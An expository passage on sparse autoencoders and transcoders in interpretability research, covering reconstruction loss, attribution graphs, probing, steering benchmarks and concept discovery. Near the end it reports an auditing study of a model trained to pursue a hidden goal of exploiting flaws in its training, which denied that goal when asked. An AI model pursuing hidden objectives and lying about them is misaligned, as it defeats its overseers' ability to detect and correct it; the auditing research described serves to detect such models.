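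Researchers check the first requirement by replacing the activation at one layer with the dictionary's reconstruction and measuring how much the model's loss rises. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. A rise of 0.1 means this probability falls by about 10% on a typical token.

A raw rise is hard to judge, so many papers convert it into a share of the loss recovered. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the common formula

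$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the model's normal loss, $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does no harm, and a score of 0 means that it is no better than zeros.

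This measure makes dictionaries look better than they are, because it compares the damage they do with the much greater damage done by deleting a whole activation. If deletion left GPT-2 guessing at random among its 50,257 tokens, its loss would be about 10.8. In tests by Delisle and Tan, GPT-2's normal loss was 3.96 and an SAE raised it by 0.081, so the SAE would score 98.8%. An SAE that raised the loss three times as much would still score 96.5%.

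The best-known example is an SAE with 16 million atoms that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained on GPT-4 (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). It scored 98.2%, but with its reconstructions in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of the compute used for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues considered compute the more natural scale. Bushnaq and colleagues' weight decomposition did about as well by this standard (12%), though on a far smaller model.

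Delisle and Tan's November 2026 figures cover a range of open models. The last column shows the result when they kept the direction with extremely large values out of the SAE.

| Model | Rise in loss, standard SAE | Rise in loss, large direction kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.159 | 0.147 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.115 | 0.065 |
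| Gemma-2-9B | 0.080 | 0.078 |

With the standard SAEs, the probability of the right token falls by about 8% in the best case and 21% in the worst. Keeping one direction separate nearly halves the damage in Qwen, so part of the loss there comes from how the SAE handles that direction. Vompa's step-by-step encoder more than halves the damage in another model. Both changes keep the decoder linear.

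These are moderate losses for a method that describes each activation with a few dozen or a few hundred numbers, but they matter if someone wants to explain a behaviour that depends on the missing part. In 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that an SAE's errors harm a model more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that SAEs lose exactly what the network needs. But *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that later work found no such difference when the random change points from one real activation towards another. Changes in most random directions have little effect on a model, so they make a poor comparison.

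### What the missing part consists of

Gao and colleagues found that their SAEs' squared error fell steadily as they added atoms, but that a curve levelling off above zero fitted the trend much better than one falling to zero. Their formula for GPT-4 puts this floor at about 20% of the variance with 32 active atoms and 18% with 128. The formula must fail for large enough dictionaries, because a dictionary with unlimited atoms could include one close to every possible activation and reconstruct each activation with a single atom. At realistic sizes, though, sparse sums seem unable to capture part of the activations. Gao and colleagues suggested that this part might be some other kind of structure, or simply noise.

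Engels and colleagues split the errors of SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 into a linear error, which is the best linear prediction of the error from the original activation, and a nonlinear error, which is the remainder. The linear part explained 15% to 72% of the error's variance, depending on the SAE. In the middle layers, when the number of active atoms was fixed, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same size. When the researchers trained a new SAE on each part, the one for the nonlinear error left more of the variance unexplained (59% compared with 54%), and its atoms were slightly harder to interpret. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size.

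The nonlinear error could come from curved features or from the SAE's own encoder. In the three-atom example, the one-step encoder makes no error at $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, but at their midpoint, $(0.5, 0.5)$, the error equals the point itself. No linear function of the data can produce that pattern, even though the data are plain sums. Engels and colleagues tried a stronger encoder with the same atoms. It cut the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part, which suggests that the encoder is not the main cause. However, the atoms had been trained with the weaker encoder, and training with the stronger one might have produced different atoms.

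A large error doesn't prove nonlinearity either, because the dictionary may simply lack atoms for rare features. Olah made this point in Anthropic's July 2024 update, comparing such features to dark matter. Suppose a network has 1.3 billion features, which are nearly perpendicular directions that add together and are equally strong when present. Suppose also that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $1/i$. A dictionary with perfect atoms for the 13 million most common features would still miss about 21% of the variance, and one with ten times as many atoms would miss about 11%.

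In this imaginary network, the error keeps falling as the dictionary grows. The constant nonlinear error in Gemma's middle layers doesn't fit that pattern, so missing features explain the linear part of the error better than the nonlinear part. But if some features are too rare to isolate, as Olah suspected, even an error that researchers can't reduce may consist partly of linear features.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

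The replacement test shows whether a dictionary preserves what one layer passes on, but not how the next layer uses it. Researchers use transcoders to try to describe this computation. A transformer alternates attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, with MLP layers, which process each position separately. A transcoder is trained to produce an MLP's output from the MLP's input using only a few active atoms, whereas an SAE is trained to reproduce the activation it receives.

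This lets a transcoder describe a nonlinear step that no dictionary of activations can. For example, it needs only one atom to represent a unit that computes $\max(0, a+b-1)$, which detects when two features are both present. The atom's encoder adds $a$ and $b$ and applies a threshold at 1. More complicated functions need more atoms, each for a different case. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) found atoms in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these activate atoms for answers ending in 5. The result looks like a table of sums, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark described addition in other models as adding angles.

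Ameisen and colleagues used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, in which an atom reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of every later MLP. For a given prompt, they also hold two other nonlinear steps fixed at the values they had in the original model: how much attention each position pays to the others, and the numbers by which the model rescales its activations. The input to atom $t$, before its threshold, is then a plain sum

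$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of an earlier atom and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. The sum also includes terms for the words of the prompt and for the transcoder's errors. Drawing each term as an arrow gives an attribution graph, a map of how the input led to one particular output. The researchers then remove the arrows and atoms that matter least.

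They first tested the transcoder without these fixed values or any correction for its errors. In an 18-layer model, they replaced all the MLPs at once with a transcoder of 10 million atoms. The most likely next token matched the original model's for 50% of the prompts. They chose the prompts at random from those where the original model predicted the right token with a probability below 80%, so this figure leaves out easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often. The reconstruction error averaged only about 11.5% across layers, but errors in early layers affect all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million atoms had an error of 21.7%.

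Attribution graphs use a corrected version, which adds back the exact error at every layer and so always gives the original model's output on the prompt itself. That agreement is no evidence that the graph is right, so Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both versions and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine of about 0.8) but differed by about 40% in squared size. The differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs did better at ranking connections. The influence they assigned to one atom over another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect on the second atom of switching off the first.

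Here too, a dictionary can reconstruct an MLP's output well and still be a poor replacement for it. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares transcoders with versions of the MLPs that use only a few of their own neurons at a time. The transcoders' reconstruction error fell between those of two of these sparsified MLPs, but the transcoders changed the model's predictions substantially more than any of the sparsified MLPs did. The paper also argues that many transcoder atoms essentially duplicate single neurons. If so, some of what a transcoder finds was already visible in the network's own neurons.

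Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter. In one, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, atoms for Dallas activated atoms for Texas, which combined with atoms for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas atoms and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected if it first identifies the state. The graph also contained a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both paths.

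One of several causes of the failures is that the graphs take the attention pattern as given, so they can't explain it. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph for the next word shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention to the graphs. Attention depends on the dot product of vectors from two positions, so explaining it requires considering pairs of atoms, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of atoms.

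In other cases the dictionary causes the problem. When a request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was reconstruction error, and the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. Atoms can also be too specific. Twelve different prompts led Haiku to output "during", but no single atom was active for all twelve, so Ameisen and colleagues had to group related atoms by hand.

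Other groups have replicated and extended the method. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring the atoms of language models, hosts this work by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Detecting a known concept

Many practical tasks start with a concept to detect, such as harmful intent in a user's request. Gao and colleagues tried 61 such tasks and found that the best single atom did better than the best single coordinate of the activation. A single coordinate is a weak baseline, because anyone with labelled examples can train a linear classifier on all the coordinates.

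In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues applied a stricter test, comparing classifiers built on SAE atoms with ordinary ones across 113 datasets. They also tried harder conditions that should have favoured a dictionary of meaningful concepts, for example few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets. But when the researchers used a selection procedure to choose the best method for each dataset, adding SAEs to the options didn't reliably improve the results. SAEs also looked promising for spotting mislabelled data and misleading correlations, but simple methods did about as well.

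Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in March 2025. They trained classifiers to detect harmful requests and tested them on kinds of attack absent from the training data. An ordinary linear classifier was nearly perfect. The best single SAE atom couldn't fit the training examples, and a combination of about 20 atoms could but did distinctly worse on the new attacks. Training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

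The team, led by Neel Nanda, then gave SAE research a lower priority. They had hoped that an imperfect dictionary could still be useful, and this task seemed like a fair test. They also doubted that gradual improvements would fix the known problems, such as missing concepts and atoms that fail to activate when they should. They still expected SAEs to help with exploring a model. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues went further in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, arguing that researchers should choose tasks on which they can measure progress towards safety and use the simplest method that works, instead of trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Barez and colleagues list this "pragmatic" approach as one of six research orientations in the field, alongside the "ambitious" one it was meant to replace.

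Google continued some work on dictionaries. Later in 2025, it released Gemma Scope 2, which *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes as a set of SAEs and transcoders for all the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Steering towards a known concept

Researchers can also steer a model with an atom by setting the atom's coefficient to a high value while the model writes. The benchmark AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests steering by having a model follow an instruction while bringing in an unrelated concept, such as baseball. Another language model gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but 2, 2 and 0 give zero, so mentioning baseball often can't make up for incoherent text.

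Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning the model. SAEs did much worse. In a second test, detecting concepts, SAEs also did worse than a direction computed by subtracting one average activation from another.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the atoms were better than their labels. AxBench had used Neuronpedia's labels, which a language model writes after reading texts on which an atom is active. Jørgensen and Hansen instead looked for atoms whose activity matched one of the topic tags that users had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. They also dropped atoms that had little effect on the model's output and chose the steering strength separately for each atom, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all.

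With these changes, steering Gemma 2 9B through an SAE scored about as well on several forums as AxBench's result for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap had mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, so the SAE's remaining disadvantage is largely in fluency and following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering a form of "controlled damage" to the model and don't recommend it for products.

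Their results don't overturn AxBench, because they kept at most 50 matches between atoms and tags for each forum and tested only those. The results show what well-chosen atoms can do, but a dictionary often lacks a good atom for the particular concept someone wants to steer towards.

### Whether linearity is to blame

The methods that beat the SAEs were usually linear classifiers, which should also have struggled if the activations had been too nonlinear for dictionaries to work. In DeepMind's experiments, a linear classifier did worse on the new attacks when trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, so the SAE had discarded information that a linear classifier could have used.

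The three-atom example shows how a linear classifier can outperform a single atom even when features add perfectly. The "green" atom misses green squares, but a classifier with weights $(1,0)$ correctly gives 1 for both a green thing and a green square. Someone could get the same result by combining the "green" and "green square" atoms, but would first have to know that both are relevant. A real concept may be spread over dozens of atoms, some of them missing from the dictionary.

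Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, tested more directly whether linearity is the problem. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research had shown that the model relies on three facts: the name that occurs once, the name that is repeated, and which of them comes first. Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from these facts by hand. The atom for "Mary occurs once", for example, is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences. Each activation is then approximately

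$$\bar{x} + u_{\text{Mary}} + v_{\text{John}} + w_{\text{Mary first}}$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the overall average.

The model could still do the task when these sums replaced the outputs of the relevant attention heads. Swapping one atom for another, such as $u_{\text{Mary}}$ for $u_{\text{Anna}}$, mostly changed the answer as intended. SAEs trained on sentences of this kind also preserved the model's performance, and the newer types allowed edits almost as good as those with the handmade dictionary. SAEs trained on general web text did not preserve performance.

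All three are linear dictionaries, so linearity can't explain why only one of them failed. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the training data caused the failure. An SAE for general text has to spread a limited number of atoms over everything the model might read, and these sentences are a tiny part of that. But they tested a single task with a fixed sentence pattern in a small model, and they could build the handmade dictionary only because others had already worked out what the model was doing.

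The steering results are harder to interpret. The best method, prompting, isn't a linear edit of activations, and other methods that add a fixed vector to the activations also did poorly on AxBench. Perhaps adding a vector is too crude a way to introduce a concept, as it can be for concepts that lie on a curve. But developers also train these models to follow written instructions, which gives prompting an advantage unrelated to geometry.

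Most of these failures concern which atoms an SAE learns and when it activates them. The failure to explain attention instead comes from a product of activations that no list of atoms for a single position can describe. Curved features might cause part of the constant error in middle layers, but nobody has shown this yet.

### Finding something nobody was looking for

A classifier needs labels and a prompt needs a request, so neither is much help to someone who doesn't know what to look for. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Kleinberg and colleagues argue that the difference between discovering unknown concepts and acting on known ones explains why SAEs can fail on tests like those above and still be useful.

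Planning in poems is one such discovery. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Atoms for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise that line and find a rhyme only at the end. Suppressing these atoms and activating one for "green" changed the last word of the line, but only when done at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. They can't tell whether Haiku doesn't plan in the other half or their transcoder lacks the atoms. Atoms also led Gurnee and colleagues to the curve that Haiku uses to count characters.

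There have been some successes in auditing too. In one case study, Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Anthropic had trained to pursue a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in its own training process. The model denied this when asked, but the researchers could identify atoms involved in pursuing the goal from the graphs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) had four teams investigate such a model without telling them what was wrong with it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using SAEs as well as analysis of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, failed. This shows that access to a model's internals and training data can matter a great deal, but it doesn't show how much of the success was due to SAEs.

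In all of these cases, researchers used a dictionary to form a hypothesis, then tested it on the original model. Bad atoms do less harm this way, because testing can keep a false lead out of the conclusions, even if it wastes time. But the approach also makes success harder to measure, because published discoveries don't show how many leads failed or whether a method that took less work would have found the same thing. As the random-baseline results showed, plausible labels aren't enough to answer those questions.

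Cost is a serious objection to dictionaries. Training the first Gemma Scope collection took more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3. That compute would cost roughly $200,000 to $350,000 at cloud prices, not counting the cost of generating and storing the Gemma models' activations. A linear classifier costs almost nothing by comparison, so someone with a long list of suspected concepts could train thousands of classifiers for less than the price of one collection. Ameisen and colleagues reply that researchers pay to train a transcoder only once and can then use it on every prompt they study. Public collections also spread the cost over many research groups.

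Training a dictionary is harder to justify because it doesn't give a complete and unique list of a model's concepts. Different runs give different atoms, so an auditor who finds no atom for deception can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. The dictionary may have missed it or divided it among atoms with other labels. The auditor could train another dictionary with a different size or random start, but this would take about as much computation as the first and might leave the same doubt.
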